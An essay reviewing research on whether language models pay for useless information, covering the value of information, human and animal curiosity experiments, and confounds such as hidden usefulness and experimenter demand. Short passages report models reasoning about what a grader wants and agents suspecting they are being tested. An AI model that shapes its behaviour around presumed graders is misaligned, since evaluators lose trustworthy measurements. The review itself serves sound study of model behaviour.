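# Why a language model may pay for useless information: hidden usefulness, experimenter demand and helpfulness in tests of AI curiosity

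## How a curiosity cost test works

A curiosity cost test offers a subject information with no stated use and records whether the subject will give something up to get it. The design comes from research on animals and people. Pigeons and starlings will give up part of an expected reward for an early sign of whether the reward is coming. Researchers can make the same kind of offer to a language model, the type of AI system behind chat assistants. Wanting to know things would be a preference, and researchers already look for stable preferences in these models, partly out of concern for safety and partly because some philosophers think that preferences bear on whether an AI system has a welfare of its own.

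If a subject gives up something it values to get information it cannot use, it seems to want the information for its own sake, which researchers call intrinsic valuation. *Priority Transparency, Admission Chances, and Information Acquisition in School Choice* (2026), a school-admissions experiment on people, measures curiosity by how much a person will pay for information when the chance of admission is zero.

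Giving something up for information shows curiosity only if the sacrifice is a real loss to the subject and the subject considers the information useless, whatever the experimenter believes. Experimenters can come close to meeting both conditions with people, but it is uncertain whether either holds for a language model.

### When information has no use

Decision theorists measure the usefulness of information by how much it improves a choice. Take someone who must pick an action $a$ without knowing the state of the world $\omega$, and whose payoff is $U(a,\omega)$. A signal $s$ may arrive before the choice. Its instrumental value is

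$$V=\mathbb{E}_s\Big[\max_a \mathbb{E}[U(a,\omega)\mid s]\Big]-\max_a \mathbb{E}[U(a,\omega)].$$

The first term is the expected payoff of someone who sees the signal and then picks the best action. The second is the expected payoff of the best action without the signal.

In a simple example, a language model has 20 points in a card game. A face-down card is equally likely to be red or black, and the model earns 10 points for guessing its colour correctly. A blind guess earns 5 points on average, while a guess made after looking at the card earns 10. Looking therefore has an instrumental value of 5 points, so to maximise its score, the model should pay 2 points to look.

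Now suppose the game is over. The model has 20 points, and the face-down card never affected its score. The model can pay 2 points to see the card. It has no moves left that knowing the colour could improve, so the two terms of the formula are equal and $V$ is zero. The model ends with 18 points if it pays and 20 if it doesn't. An experimenter would repeat this offer in many fresh conversations and report the payment rate, which is the share of trials in which the model pays to see the card.

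Information can also have no instrumental value when the subject still has a choice to make. If the same action is best after every possible signal, the subject will take it with or without the signal, so the expected payoff is the same. For example, a forecast that will give either a 70 or a 90 per cent chance of rain has no instrumental value to a person who takes an umbrella whenever the chance is above 30 per cent.

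Before subtracting the points charged for the information, $V$ is never negative, because a rational chooser can always ignore what it learns. *Extrapolating Volition with Recursive Information Markets* (2026) includes a proof of this for any agent that updates its beliefs by the rules of probability. So in the card example, the only reason to decline the information is to avoid losing 2 points.

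### People who paid to know early

Bennett, Bode and colleagues (2016), in *Intrinsic Valuation of Information in Decision Making under Uncertainty*, adapted a task from animal research to find out whether people would pay for information of this kind. Their results cover two experiments, each with 40 staff and students of the University of Melbourne. On every trial the participant had an even chance of winning 20 cents or nothing. The result came after a delay (18 seconds in the first experiment), during which five cards turned over one by one. The participant chose in advance which of two sets of cards to watch. In the informative set, mostly black cards meant a win and mostly red cards a loss. In the other set, the colours had no connection with the result.

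Watching the informative set cost 0, 1, 3 or 5 cents, depending on the trial. The computer deducted the price only from a win, so nobody could lose money by looking, and fear of losses could not affect the decision. This also halved the average price, so the highest price reduced the average value of a 10-cent lottery to 7.5 cents. That is still a substantial cut for learning the result a few seconds early.

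Participants chose the informative set on 43.95 per cent of trials in the first experiment and 42.89 per cent in the second. A quarter of all trials were free. Even if everyone looked on every free trial, they must have paid on at least about 25 per cent of the priced trials in the first experiment. The payment rate fell steadily as the price rose. Participants gave up 2.87 per cent of their available winnings in the first experiment and 2.75 per cent in the second. Buying the information every time would have cost them 11.25 per cent, so most participants were choosy.

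Bennett and colleagues tried to rule out any use for the information. They told participants that the computer had settled every result in advance and that the choice of cards did not affect it. The two sets looked alike and ran for the same time, so nobody could pay to finish sooner. The payment rate showed no significant change over the seven blocks of the first experiment, though it should have dropped if people had paid at first to learn how the game worked. To keep participants attentive to both sets, the researchers sometimes replaced a card with a white X and charged participants a dollar if they failed to respond to it.

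The task also gave participants no earlier decision to check. The economists Eliaz and Schotter had argued in 2010 that people pay for useless information to feel surer of a decision they have already made. To rule out the same explanation, the card example uses a card that had no part in the model's earlier choices, because a card that showed whether the last guess was right would be feedback.

The researchers found payment rates above zero at every price, but a participant who sometimes presses the wrong key by accident will also produce a rate above zero. Their better evidence comes from comparing two mathematical accounts of the choices, both of which allow for random error. The first assumes that people care only about money, and it predicted too little looking for every participant. The second multiplies the value of each waiting state by $e^{-kH}$, where $H$ is the uncertainty about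 the result in that state (1 bit at even odds, 0 when the result is known) and $k$ is the participant's dislike of uncertainty. The second account fitted 37 of the 40 participants in the first experiment better, and it kept its advantage when the researchers dropped the free trials.

Bennett and colleagues point out that they could rewrite the uncertainty penalty as a bonus for information and get equivalent predictions. So a payment can't show whether a person enjoys finding out or hates waiting in doubt. Intrinsic valuation covers both, but only the first is quite what most people mean by curiosity.

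Kim, Sakaki and Murayama (2023), in *Metacognition of curiosity*, used a game closer to the card example, with points in place of cents. Across five versions of the experiment, 243 people watched a face-down card for five seconds. A heart earned them 50 or 100 points. They could reveal the card early for 0, 10 or 20 points, but this didn't change the card or shorten the trial. In three versions, the card turned over at the end regardless. In the other two, it stayed hidden unless the participant revealed it, as in the card example, although a running total at the end of each block partly revealed the answer. People revealed cards more often than they had predicted, by 6.58 percentage points on average. They looked less often when the price was higher, and they paid 20 points so rarely that the researchers left that price out of one version.

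Kim and colleagues told participants that a cash bonus would depend on their points, without revealing the exchange rate. Everyone received the same small sum in the end, but during the game participants had a reason to care about their score.

### What counts as a cost for a language model

Experimental economists make tokens valuable by promising to exchange them for money, which participants already want. This standard method is called induced value. A language model has no living expenses, so it is far from clear that telling it each point is worth a dollar gives it anything to lose.

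Belotti, Coniglio and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Effort*, gave 23 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic eight tasks that economists use to measure effort, such as adding numbers and counting the zeros in a table. One prompt promised 50 cents for each correct answer, and another ruled out any payment. Average accuracy was 68.6 per cent with the promise and 68.1 per cent without it, a difference that chance could easily explain. This is weaker evidence than it may appear that money doesn't affect how hard models try, because a model that already does its best at addition can't try harder.

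Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, used tasks that a model can do visibly better or worse. They first asked seven models to choose between pairs of outcomes, such as saving different numbers of people in different countries, and found that each model ranked the outcomes consistently. They then told the models that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's essay, grant abstract, incident report or translation won a competition. A panel of other language models, which were not told the prize, preferred the work done for a highly ranked outcome 51.2 per cent of the time, which is chance level. When the researchers instead added an instruction to take the greatest care, the panel preferred the resulting work 76.8 per cent of the time. *Do LLMs Have Desires?*, an informal account of the same project, reports that a strong exhortation did not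 improve scores on standard science, mathematics and coding benchmarks, which supports the suspicion that accuracy tests like Belotti's leave little room for extra effort.

Neither experiment asked a model to spend anything, and a subject that won't work harder for points might still prefer 20 of them to 18. There is less evidence on choices. *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models* (2025) measured how consistently models choose, on an index where 1 means perfect consistency with some stable set of preferences. Deleting the payment scheme from the prompt lowered a GPT model's score by 0.004 in choices about risk. Multiplying the stakes made the choices of Qwen, a Chinese model, considerably less consistent, so the numbers in a prompt can affect choices, though not in the way wages would.

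Experimenters often tell the model to want points. The prompts in *Beyond Behavioural Trade-Offs* (2026) describe a game in which the model picks a number from 1 to 3 and receives that many points. They give the model the goal of maximising points, then attach pain or pleasure to the highest number. Models don't always follow the stated goal. According to *Beyond Mimicry* (2025), Keeling and colleagues found in 2024 that Claude 3.5 would give up points in a similar game to avoid pain, even though the pain was only described in the prompt.

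In the card example, if the prompt sets no goal, 2 points may be worth nothing to the model, in which case spending them shows nothing. If the prompt tells the model to finish with as many points as possible, a refusal to spend them may be simple obedience. Spending them would then show that something outweighed an instruction, which is a different finding from a person's willingness to part with money.

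It seems best to define a cost by behaviour, as something a model reliably avoids when it would get nothing in return. An experimenter can check this by offering to sell the model a card that the prompt describes as blank. If the model pays 2 points for the blank card about as often as for a card with hidden content, the points are not working as a price. Raising the price from 2 points to 10 is a useful second check, but it isn't decisive, because a model could have learned from its training text that people buy less when things cost more.

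Requiring a model to do work to see the card may be a better test than taking points from it. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, had 20 models choose between a shorter and a longer version of the same task and then do the version they had chosen. Some tasks were tedious, such as putting words in alphabetical order, and others were creative, such as inventing metaphors. When tedious and creative tasks were the same length, the models were usually more likely to pick the short version of the tedious ones, and the gap was wider in more capable models. An experimenter could therefore require a model to actually write out forty lines of alphabetical sorting in exchange for the card. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Wellbeing* reports that models try to end bad experiences when they get the chance, so an experimenter might instead require the model to stay in an unpleasant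 exchange for a few more turns. Both methods need the blank-card check as much as points do.

### Why the model might pay anyway

Even with a real price, the model has to believe that the card is useless. Participants in the first Melbourne experiment relied on instructions for this too, but they also played 112 trials in which they could see that looking changed nothing. A model offered the card in a fresh conversation has only the experimenter's message, and it can't check that no further round is coming.

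*Adding Decision Problem Makes Information More Valuable* (2026) studies what happens when a decision-maker faces an additional, separate decision. If the payoffs of the two decisions add up, the total value of a piece of information is the sum of its values for each decision. Seeing the card is worth zero for the finished game. But if the model suspects that the colour will matter in another decision, the total value is above zero, and a strong enough suspicion would justify spending the 2 points.

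A language model has probably also read about experiments like this one. The Bennett study, public since 2016, mainly found that people pay. Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026), in *Mimicry Without Understanding*, tested whether such reading affects a model's loss aversion, the tendency to weigh losses more heavily than equal gains. They gave two older models, GPT-4o and Qwen 2.5, abstracts of scientific papers that reported strong or weak loss aversion in people, then offered the models a series of gambles. The models showed more loss aversion when the abstracts reported strong loss aversion, even though the papers described it as a bias. The prompt had told the models to answer using only the text provided, so some of this is compliance. But in another experiment without that instruction, the models also took on the bias of the human participants they had read about. The effect may not carry over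 in full from text in a prompt to text in training data, but a model might still buy the card because it has read about people doing so in similar experiments.

A model might buy the card for three reasons other than curiosity. It may see hidden instrumental value in the card, meaning that it expects to use the information later even though the instructions rule this out. It may respond to demand characteristics, the features of an experiment that let a subject work out what the experimenter hopes to see, and buy the card because exploration looks like the wanted result. Or it may be playing the assistant role, the helpful character a chat model learns in training, and showing interest in whatever someone presents to it.

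A convincing test would charge a language model for information that the experimenter has declared useless, and would control for all three explanations. As of December 2026, no published study is known to do this, though one may exist. Some existing studies each include part of the design.

*The Curious Language Model* (2025) presents CuriosiTree, a method that helps a model choose which sources to consult by weighing the information it expects from each against the cost. The sources have costs, but the information serves the task. *From Questions to Decisions* (2026) tests whether models ask people for the facts that a decision depends on, and it includes control cases in which the missing fact doesn't change the best plan. A card test would need similar controls. In *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models* (2026), models may open up to two, three or four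 of seven information cards before choosing between two options. The prompt sets no price for a card, and the cards can inform the choice. The prompt also opens by telling the model that it is a participant in a decision-making study, which could prompt it to guess the study's purpose.

Research that has curiosity in its title mostly measures something other than payment. *What Makes a Question Curious?* (2026) examines the questions that models ask in conversations with people, and acknowledges that its labels may confuse curiosity with uncertainty or with carrying on the task. Wang (2026), in *Why Did Apple Fall*, found that instructing models to imitate curious strategies improved their performance on selected tasks. This means that a model can produce curious-looking behaviour on request, which is a concern for a card test. The closest study to a curiosity cost test is Tagliabue and Dung's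 *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model* (2025), which charged models coins in a virtual building with rooms full of messages. However, the models had already seen previews of those messages and were never told that the messages were useless.

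## The view that paying shows curiosity

The most direct explanation for a payment is that the buyer wanted what it bought. If someone pays to find out whether a stranger's lottery ticket won, most people would call that curiosity without further evidence of the motive. The case for reading a language model's payment the same way comes from research on animals, which can't report their motives.

In *Monkeys are curious about counterfactual outcomes*, Wang and Hayden (2019) give three criteria for calling an animal curious: it is willing to give up reward for information, the information brings it no immediate instrumental or strategic benefit, and how much reward it will give up depends systematically on how much information is available.

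A curiosity cost test that only records whether the subject pays covers the sacrifice and the uselessness, but not the link between price and information. Wang and Hayden measured the amount of information by its Shannon entropy, which is also the measure of uncertainty in Bennett and colleagues' model of human choices. If outcome $i$ has probability $p_i$, the entropy in bits is

$$H=-\sum_i p_i\log_2 p_i.$$

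In the card example, learning the colour of a card that is equally likely to be red or black gives 1 bit of information. If nine-tenths of the deck is red, it gives only about 0.47 bits, because the card is probably red. A subject that wants to know the colour should pay more to see the card from the even deck. A subject that buys everything, or sometimes picks the wrong option by accident, has no reason to treat the two decks differently.

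### Good news and information

Monkeys had come close to meeting these criteria before. Blanchard, Hayden and Bromberg-Martin (2015) found in *Orbitofrontal cortex uses distinct codes for different choice attributes* that monkeys reliably gave up water to learn the result of a gamble in advance. According to a University of Rochester news release, they did so even when the winnings were up to 25 per cent lower, and knowing the result early didn't get them their drink any sooner.

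The problem is that this information was about a coming reward. *To know or not to know?* (Ajuwon, Monteiro and colleagues, 2024) reviews many experiments of this type. The animal usually chooses between two options, each followed by a short delay and then either food or nothing. One option immediately produces a signal, such as a coloured light, that shows whether food is coming. Pigeons and starlings prefer that option even when it is five times less profitable than the other.

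A pigeon could choose the informative option without caring about information. Through ordinary conditioning, a light that regularly comes before food becomes attractive in itself, while the light that means no food deters the bird only weakly or not at all. The pigeon then keeps choosing the informative option because it sometimes produces the attractive light. Ajuwon and colleagues report that pigeons don't seem interested in signals that clearly indicate only bad outcomes, although bad news reduces uncertainty just as good news does.

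Conditioning may not fully explain the preference for advance information in every species. Rats chose the informative option even when no conspicuous signal announced the food. Goldfish showed no preference, which suggests that conditioning doesn't always produce one. But as long as the information predicts a reward, it is hard to tell whether an animal wants to know or just likes good news. *Monkeys are curious about counterfactual outcomes* describes this as a confound in earlier animal research, and its experiment was designed to avoid it.

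### The gamble the monkey didn't take

Wang and Hayden let macaques choose between two gambles for a drink. If a monkey chose one of them, it also saw how the other would have turned out. *Counterfactual curiosity* (Fitzgibbon and Murayama, 2022) reports that the monkeys chose this informative gamble more often than chance, even when its expected value was lower.

Suppose, for illustration, that the informative gamble has a 50 per cent chance of a full cup and the other has a 60 per cent chance. A monkey that takes the informative gamble gives up a tenth of a cup on average. In return it learns what the other gamble would have given, which has no effect on the drink it gets. The monkeys were willing to give up more when the entropy of the unchosen gamble was higher, so they met the third criterion too.

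People also seek information they cannot use. Fitzgibbon and Murayama describe a game in which participants earned points by pumping up a balloon and won nothing if it burst. Afterwards, participants would spend time, effort and, to a lesser extent, money to learn how far they could have gone. They did this even when the game had only one round, and the answer made them feel worse. In a brain-imaging study, *Role of the striatum in counterfactual information seeking*, regions that respond to food and money were more active when people chose to look, even after the researchers allowed for what people had to give up to do so.

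The macaque result is less secure than the human one. In *For the Sake of Curiosity*, Haseltine (2023) gave a related task to people, rhesus macaques and capuchin monkeys, and only the people sought out the unchosen outcome more often than chance. The effect in macaques may therefore depend on details of the task. *Intrinsic recreation of moderately uncertain events in macaques* (Iki, Iwaoki and colleagues, 2026) provides newer support. Japanese macaques played a touchscreen game with no rewards, in which two buttons made a puppet appear and its position varied more randomly with one button than with the other. When the monkeys could perceive the difference, they shifted towards the button with an intermediate amount of randomness. They gave up nothing to do this, but a taste for food signals can't easily explain it. The result also suggests that interest may not keep rising with uncertainty,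 although a strict reading of the third criterion would require it to.

The criteria may also be too demanding. *Comparative curiosity*, which compares great apes with children, objects that the criteria fit only very specific scenarios. An ape that tries an unfamiliar food fails the test, however curious it is, because it gives up nothing and learns something it can use. Similarly, a language model that refuses to buy the card might still be curious about other things.

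### Paying in pain

In *When knowledge hurts*, Bode, Sun and colleagues (2023) asked 40 people to accept pain for information, a greater sacrifice than a few cents or a sip of water. On each of 96 trials, participants watched an animated coin flip. They knew the two possible prizes, such as 20 and 60 points, but not which colour of the coin went with which prize. To learn this before the flip, they had to accept a few seconds of heat on the forearm.

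The researchers set the temperature for each person beforehand so that the heat caused low, moderate or high pain. High pain meant a rating of 15 on a 20-point scale, which took 45.8°C on average. Participants who refused the heat waited just as long and saw the coin land, but never learned what they had won on that trial. Winnings were added to their total whether or not they accepted the heat. In the Bennett experiments, by contrast, everyone eventually learned the result.

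Participants accepted even high pain in nearly half of the trials. They accepted pain less often as it got worse, which is good evidence that they wanted to avoid it. Their choices were also stable between blocks with the same level of pain, much as in the first Bennett experiment.

Higher stakes made people more willing to accept pain. In the researchers' statistical model, an increase of one standard deviation in the gap between the prizes multiplied the odds of accepting by about 2.6, and the same increase in the average prize multiplied them by about 1.9. Neither the gap nor the average should matter to someone who only wants to win more, because knowing the prize couldn't change it.

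Higher stakes don't add information in Shannon's sense either. A fair coin flip between two different prizes carries 1 bit whether the prizes are 20 and 40 points or 35 and 85. If people had cared only about the number of bits, they would have accepted the same amount of pain in both cases. They seem to have accepted more pain to learn about things that mattered more to them.

### More than one reason to look

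Relief from uncertainty and the pleasure of looking forward to a prize could both produce this pattern. A game with two lotteries shows that people have both motives, in different proportions. The 257 players would receive a prize from each lottery but could see only one of the prizes in advance. A player who wants to be as sure as possible of the total should see the prize from the lottery with the wider spread of prizes, whatever its average.

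Many players favoured the lottery with the wider spread, but most also favoured the one with the higher average prize. Almost half of the players (127) showed both tendencies. Another 43 responded only to the spread, and 45 only to the average. When the lotteries involved losses, players tended to look at the one with the smaller expected loss, which is hard to explain if they just wanted to know how much they stood to lose. Looking was free in this game. In a related task where it cost points, players were willing to pay only a little.

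Ajuwon and colleagues describe the idea that people like to savour good outcomes in advance. A person who pays for information with no practical use in order to savour good news still meets Wang and Hayden's criteria, but this motive is not much like wanting to know how something works or what is behind a door. A curiosity cost test can avoid this ambiguity by offering information that is neither good nor bad news for the subject, as in the card example, where the card never affected the model's score. The pain study suggests that this has a drawback. If people pay more when more is at stake for them, even a curious subject may not pay much for a card that doesn't affect it.

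### Applying the criteria to a language model

Wang and Hayden's criteria do not mention brains, so anyone who accepts them for macaques needs a reason to reject them for a language model. A model could in principle meet all three by giving up points to learn a colour it can't use, and giving up more when the colour is harder to guess from the deck. Varying the amount of information in this way would also help to separate curiosity from other explanations.

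A common objection to calling the model curious is that it has merely learned to look because looking was usually useful in training. Fitzgibbon and Murayama suggest that human curiosity may have a similar origin. Information about missed opportunities is often useful, so people may come to want it in general, through childhood experience and evolution, and then seek it even when it is useless. If so, a learned habit of looking doesn't clearly rule out curiosity in a model, because the same objection would apply to people. How the model came to seek the information doesn't matter, as long as it now gives up something it values to get it.

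This is a good argument, but the same payment rate is still weaker evidence of curiosity in a model than in a macaque. Ajuwon and colleagues report that in both macaques and humans, the dopamine neurons that represent the value of food and water also represent the value of information. This gives us a reason, independent of the macaque's choices, to think that something like human wanting is involved when it pays to look. Nobody has comparable evidence for a language model. A model could also be copying people it has read about, which a macaque can't do.

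### Curiosity as a mechanism

Amayuelas, Piękos and colleagues (2026) make a more fundamental objection in *Sampling Is Not Curiosity*. They argue that curiosity is "computational, not behavioral", and that current language-model agents (models that take actions over many steps, often with software tools) explore randomly instead of curiously. A model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, stay fixed while people use it. Information it finds during a task changes the text it is working from, but not how it turns text into predictions.

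Drawing on decades of work on artificial curiosity in reinforcement learning, where systems learn by trial and error, Amayuelas and colleagues list five commitments:

1. The system predicts how its environment will respond to its actions. Predictions about its own output don't count.
2. These predictions improve during the task, because of what the system observes.
3. The system chooses actions partly because it expects them to improve its predictions.
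4. The improvement lasts after the original observations have left the context window, which is the text that the model can take in at once.
5. In open-ended settings, the system decides for itself what to investigate.

A system needs only the first four to count as curious about a subject that someone else has chosen. Amayuelas and colleagues compare two versions of an agent that is studying a new material. One comes up with various hypotheses, tests them in arbitrary order and records the failures. The other works out what each hypothesis predicts, runs the experiment that will best distinguish between them, and uses the result to plan the next one. Only the second is curious on this definition.

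By this standard, buying the card in a fresh conversation is very weak evidence of curiosity. The model sees that the card is red, then the conversation ends and the model keeps nothing it learned. We also can't tell from the payment whether the model predicted anything or expected its predictions to improve.

Amayuelas and colleagues consider whether a model could meet the commitments by learning within a conversation. They grant that its predictions can improve as it reads more, which may satisfy the first two commitments. But they argue that the model still chooses its actions to serve the task and loses what it learned once the text is gone.

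### A defence of the behavioural test

We can test the claim that models act only to serve the task by seeing whether a model will give up points for useless information. Once the card game is over, knowing the colour can't help with the task. If a model reliably gives up points that it would otherwise protect to learn the colour, and gives up more when the colour is harder to guess, then the pursuit of points can't explain its choice. Another motive might, such as a wish to please the experimenter, and better experiments can investigate which motive is at work.

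Amayuelas and colleagues themselves propose behavioural tests of whether a system acts in order to learn, for use when its inner workings are hard to inspect. They would offer the system actions of similar value for the task and see whether it prefers the more informative one. This is close to a curiosity cost test with a price near zero. They also want the preference to disappear when researchers switch off the internal signal behind it, which a record of payments cannot show. They conclude only that curiosity "has not been demonstrated" in systems that nobody has tested in this way, which is a much weaker claim than that it is absent.

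The definition also arguably leaves out things that most people would call curiosity. Someone with severe amnesia can badly want to know what is in a parcel, even though they will forget the answer within minutes. It seems odd to say that they aren't curious because the knowledge won't last. Amayuelas and colleagues could answer that they are defining a useful engineering term. Their definition may well be the right one for building better research agents, but that doesn't make it the right one for finding out what a model wants.

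The two approaches can even differ on who should buy the card. Early artificial agents that were rewarded for failing to predict things could watch random static indefinitely, which is known as the noisy TV problem. Later designs rewarded the agent for getting better at predicting. Such an agent would have no reason to buy a card from a well-shuffled deck, because seeing one random colour doesn't help it predict the next. But the people in the pain study accepted painful heat to learn the result of a coin flip, which is just as random.

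Amayuelas and colleagues allow several measures of expected improvement, so their definition doesn't strictly rule those people out. But a model that refused the card might be curious in the way their paper recommends. In a test for that kind of curiosity, the information for sale would have to contain a pattern, such as the rule that generates a sequence, but still be of no use to the model.

### What models do when exploring is free

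If models had a strong general desire to find things out, they should also show it when looking is free. In *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task*, Molinaro, August and colleagues (2026) compared five models with 175 people in a game about brewing potions. On each of 144 turns, the player chose any one of six potions and tried to guess its recipe, a sequence of two or four ingredients. A surprise test at the end checked how many recipes the players knew, and the human participants earned nothing extra for learning them.

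People tended to work through the potions and then rehearse the recipes in turn. They brewed the chosen potion correctly 40 per cent of the time during the game and scored 64 per cent on the test for those potions. GPT-5 and Qwen3 32B found recipes that worked and kept repeating them. They did better than people during the game, but their scores fell sharply on the test. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did poorly in both the game and the test, although it improved when the researchers replaced the potions with acrobatic moves.

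Gemini 2.5 Pro was the exception. It learned nearly all the recipes, repeated itself about as often as people did, and rotated through the potions. Prompting it to reason step by step made it repeat itself less than people. Telling Gemini and GPT-5 to behave like the student participants made little difference overall. Even Centaur, a model trained on data from psychology experiments, poorly matched how people chose their goals.

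This counts against the idea that curiosity is a general feature of language models, but it isn't decisive. Models are trained to complete tasks, and some may have thought their job was to make successful potions. The main models also date from 2025, although the researchers reached the same conclusions with the newer GPT-5.4 on a platform that matched the human version exactly. Gemini differed from the rest, which is a good reason to test each model separately. Most models also favoured the first potion on the list, so a card test should vary whether "pay" or "decline" comes first. Otherwise a habit of picking the first option could be mistaken for an interest in the card.

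Models may also neglect useful information that they find. Amayuelas and colleagues cite a 2026 paper by Engländer and colleagues, *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*, which found that agents discover information in their environment but fail to act on it. Engländer and colleagues call this a lack of environmental curiosity. That label doesn't distinguish wanting to know something from using it, and a person can read every notice on a board without following any of them. Still, a curious agent would probably follow up a surprising discovery, particularly one that could help with its work. If a model routinely ignored such discoveries but paid to learn the colour of a card when it couldn't use the information, a general interest in its surroundings would be an unlikely explanation.

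## The view that the model expects the information to be useful

A model may pay to see the card because it thinks it might need to know the colour later. On this view, paying is often sensible, because seeing the card costs only 2 points and knowing the colour may turn out to be worth far more.

### How little suspicion is enough

Suppose the model gives probability $q$ to some later use for the colour, and that in this case knowing the colour would be worth $G$ more points than not knowing it. If the model declines the card, its score stays the same. If it pays the price $c$, it loses $c$ for certain and gains $G$ with probability $q$, so its score changes by $qG-c$ on average. A model that wants points should therefore pay whenever

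$$qG>c,\qquad\text{or equivalently}\qquad q>\frac{c}{G}.$$

In the card example, $c$ is 2 points. The model might suspect that there will be a bonus round worth 80 points for naming the colour. In that round, a blind guess would earn 40 points on average and an informed answer 80, so $G$ is 40 and the threshold is 5 per cent. A model that is 94 per cent sure the card is useless should still buy it.

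The threshold depends heavily on what the model imagines:

| Imagined later guess | Deck | $G$ | Suspicion needed at a price of 2 | Suspicion needed at a price of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 points | Half red | 40 | 5% | 25% |
| 80 points | Nine-tenths red | 8 | 25% | No suspicion is enough |
| 10 points | Half red | 5 | 40% | No suspicion is enough |

If the only use the model has in mind is another round at the game's original stakes of 10 points, it must think that use fairly likely before paying makes sense. But the expected gains from several separate possible uses add up, and the model should pay if $\sum_i q_iG_i>c$. For example, a 3 per cent chance of a use worth 40 points and a 1 per cent chance of a use worth 100 have a combined expected gain of 2.2 points, which justifies paying 2.

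The table also shows a weakness in Wang and Hayden's third criterion, that a curious subject gives up more when there is more to learn. A model that is preparing for a bonus round would also give up more to see a card from the evenly mixed deck, because it could usually guess the colour of a card from the mostly red deck without looking. Varying the deck therefore can't show whether the model is curious or expects the information to be useful.

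A weakness of the investment view is that it can explain any single payment after the fact. The experimenter doesn't observe $q$ or $G$, and a large enough imagined gain would justify paying on even a tiny suspicion. The view becomes testable when the experimenter changes the price or the chance of a later use. For example, a model with a fixed suspicion of 6 per cent and an imagined gain of 40 points should buy the card for 2 points and refuse it for 3.

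### Where the suspicion could come from

There is direct evidence that some models suspect hidden scoring. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) studied two versions of OpenAI's o3 saved partway through a training run that included no safety training. The models reasoned explicitly about what a grader wanted in 30 to 32 per cent of transcripts from tests designed to bring out this behaviour.

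An odd situation can prompt the same suspicion. *SCARCE* (2026) includes cases in which agents running GLM-5.3 had to bid for time with exactly zero seconds left before their deadline, so they could not make a positive bid. Some agents suspected a test and reasoned about what the graders would check. An offer to sell a useless card after a game has ended is similarly odd.

However, those agents concluded that the graders wanted them not to request time they couldn't use. A model that reasoned the same way about the card would decline it. A model that suspects it is being scored has a reason to learn the colour only if it expects the colour itself to matter, for instance in a final quiz. If it thinks the purchase itself earns marks, it is trying to please someone, and the content of the card is irrelevant.

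The evidence for unstated later rounds is less direct. In *Exploitation Is All You Need... for Exploration*, Rentschler and Roberts (2025) trained a small Llama language model to choose between three slot machines with unknown odds, and rewarded it only for winning, not for exploring. When the machines stayed the same for 30 rounds on average, the model closed about 70 per cent of the gap between random play and play with full knowledge of the odds. When the machines changed after almost every round, it did little better than chance. It also did no better than chance when the researchers cut its memory from 1,024 tokens (the units of text a model reads) to 32.

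So a model can learn to gather information purely because tasks recur and it can remember what happened. A chat model trained on long tasks may have learned something similar, and may give little weight to a statement that a game is over. But Rentschler and Roberts's model had seen the machines return many times, so their experiment doesn't show that a chat model expects another round after being told there won't be one.

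It is harder to call the card's colour useless if the model can save notes that it will read in later conversations. The colour could come up again, and the experimenter can't honestly say that it won't. Animals also retain information they had no use for at first. Ajuwon and colleagues report that Eurasian jays notice incidental features of their surroundings and can recall them more than 24 hours later. We can only guess whether a model without such notes expects to remember the card anyway.

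The idea that models buy information in case of a follow-up question is also conjecture, though a reasonable one. Someone who has just offered to show a card might ask about it in the next message. Chat models learn from conversations in which people do this, and a model could treat being unable to answer as worse than losing 2 points in a finished game.

A model might also expect the information to be useful because it believes that random outcomes follow a pattern. Embrey, Li and colleagues (2024), in *The effect of noninstrumental information on reward learning*, told human participants the odds of winning in advance because earlier research had found that people in such tasks tend to believe the payoffs are patterned. A model that sees a series of cards might look for a rule too, which would make every card worth buying as evidence. However, the evidence for this belief comes from people,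 and a model that sees a single card in a fresh conversation has no series to study.

Finally, a model may have learned that what a prompt mentions is usually relevant, much as pupils learn that an exam question rarely includes a number they don't need. In *The Tool-Overuse Illusion*, Zeng, You and colleagues (2026) gave models tools, such as functions they could call for outside help, but none was relevant to the user's request. Leading models still called a tool in about 20 per cent of cases, and open-source models in about 37 per cent. This fits the idea that models assume relevance, but Zeng and colleagues attribute the calls to gaps in the models' reasoning.

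Irrelevant text also makes models less accurate. *The Intrusion Pathway* (Kukreja, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) reports that putting "Computers are useful" before "The capital of Germany is" weakened five small models' support for "Berlin". The researchers traced part of the interference to a few attention heads, the components that carry information from one part of a text to another. Blocking about ten of these heads from reading the irrelevant text recovered 57 per cent of the lost accuracy on average. A sentence can therefore distract a model even if the model doesn't assume that it matters or infer why it is there. The idea that models distrust the word "useless" because prompts rarely contain useless things remains mostly speculation.

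### Calculation, habit and wanting to know

Usefulness could explain why a model pays in at least three ways. The model might estimate $qG$, compare it with the price and buy the card as an investment. It might look out of habit, without estimating the benefit, because training strengthened the habit when looking usually helped. Or it might have come to value knowing things like the colour for their own sake, because information was useful in training. The record of payments could be the same in all three cases.

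The best evidence that models often search for information without working out whether it will be useful comes from Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway*. They gave seven models questions to answer with a search tool, then made the tool return paragraphs from unrelated questions. In a copy of the conversation, they asked the model whether each result was useful. Where they recorded these judgements, the models called the failing tool's results useless 97 to 100 per cent of the time.

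Most models kept searching even after five useless results in a row. At that point, five of the seven answered at most 7 per cent of questions. Claude Haiku 4.5 reached this point on 284 questions and stopped to answer only one. When the researchers forced it to answer, it was right on 114.

A model that searches only when it expects the result to be useful might keep searching if it predicted that the tool would start working again. In some versions of the experiment the tool did recover, so a few more attempts were reasonable. But Zhang and colleagues also asked the models to estimate their chances of success if they continued and if they answered immediately. At 595 points, Llama 3.1 8B's estimates favoured answering immediately, but it answered at only 32 of them.

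The researchers then told some models that each search would carry a penalty of 0.05, compared with a reward of 1 for a correct answer. Continuing was worthwhile only if another search would raise the chance of success by more than 5 percentage points, the same threshold as in the card example. The models did not seem to weigh this trade-off carefully. The three smallest still tended to search until the deadline. Qwen3-32B responded to its own judgements to some extent, while Haiku answered almost every question regardless of what it had found.

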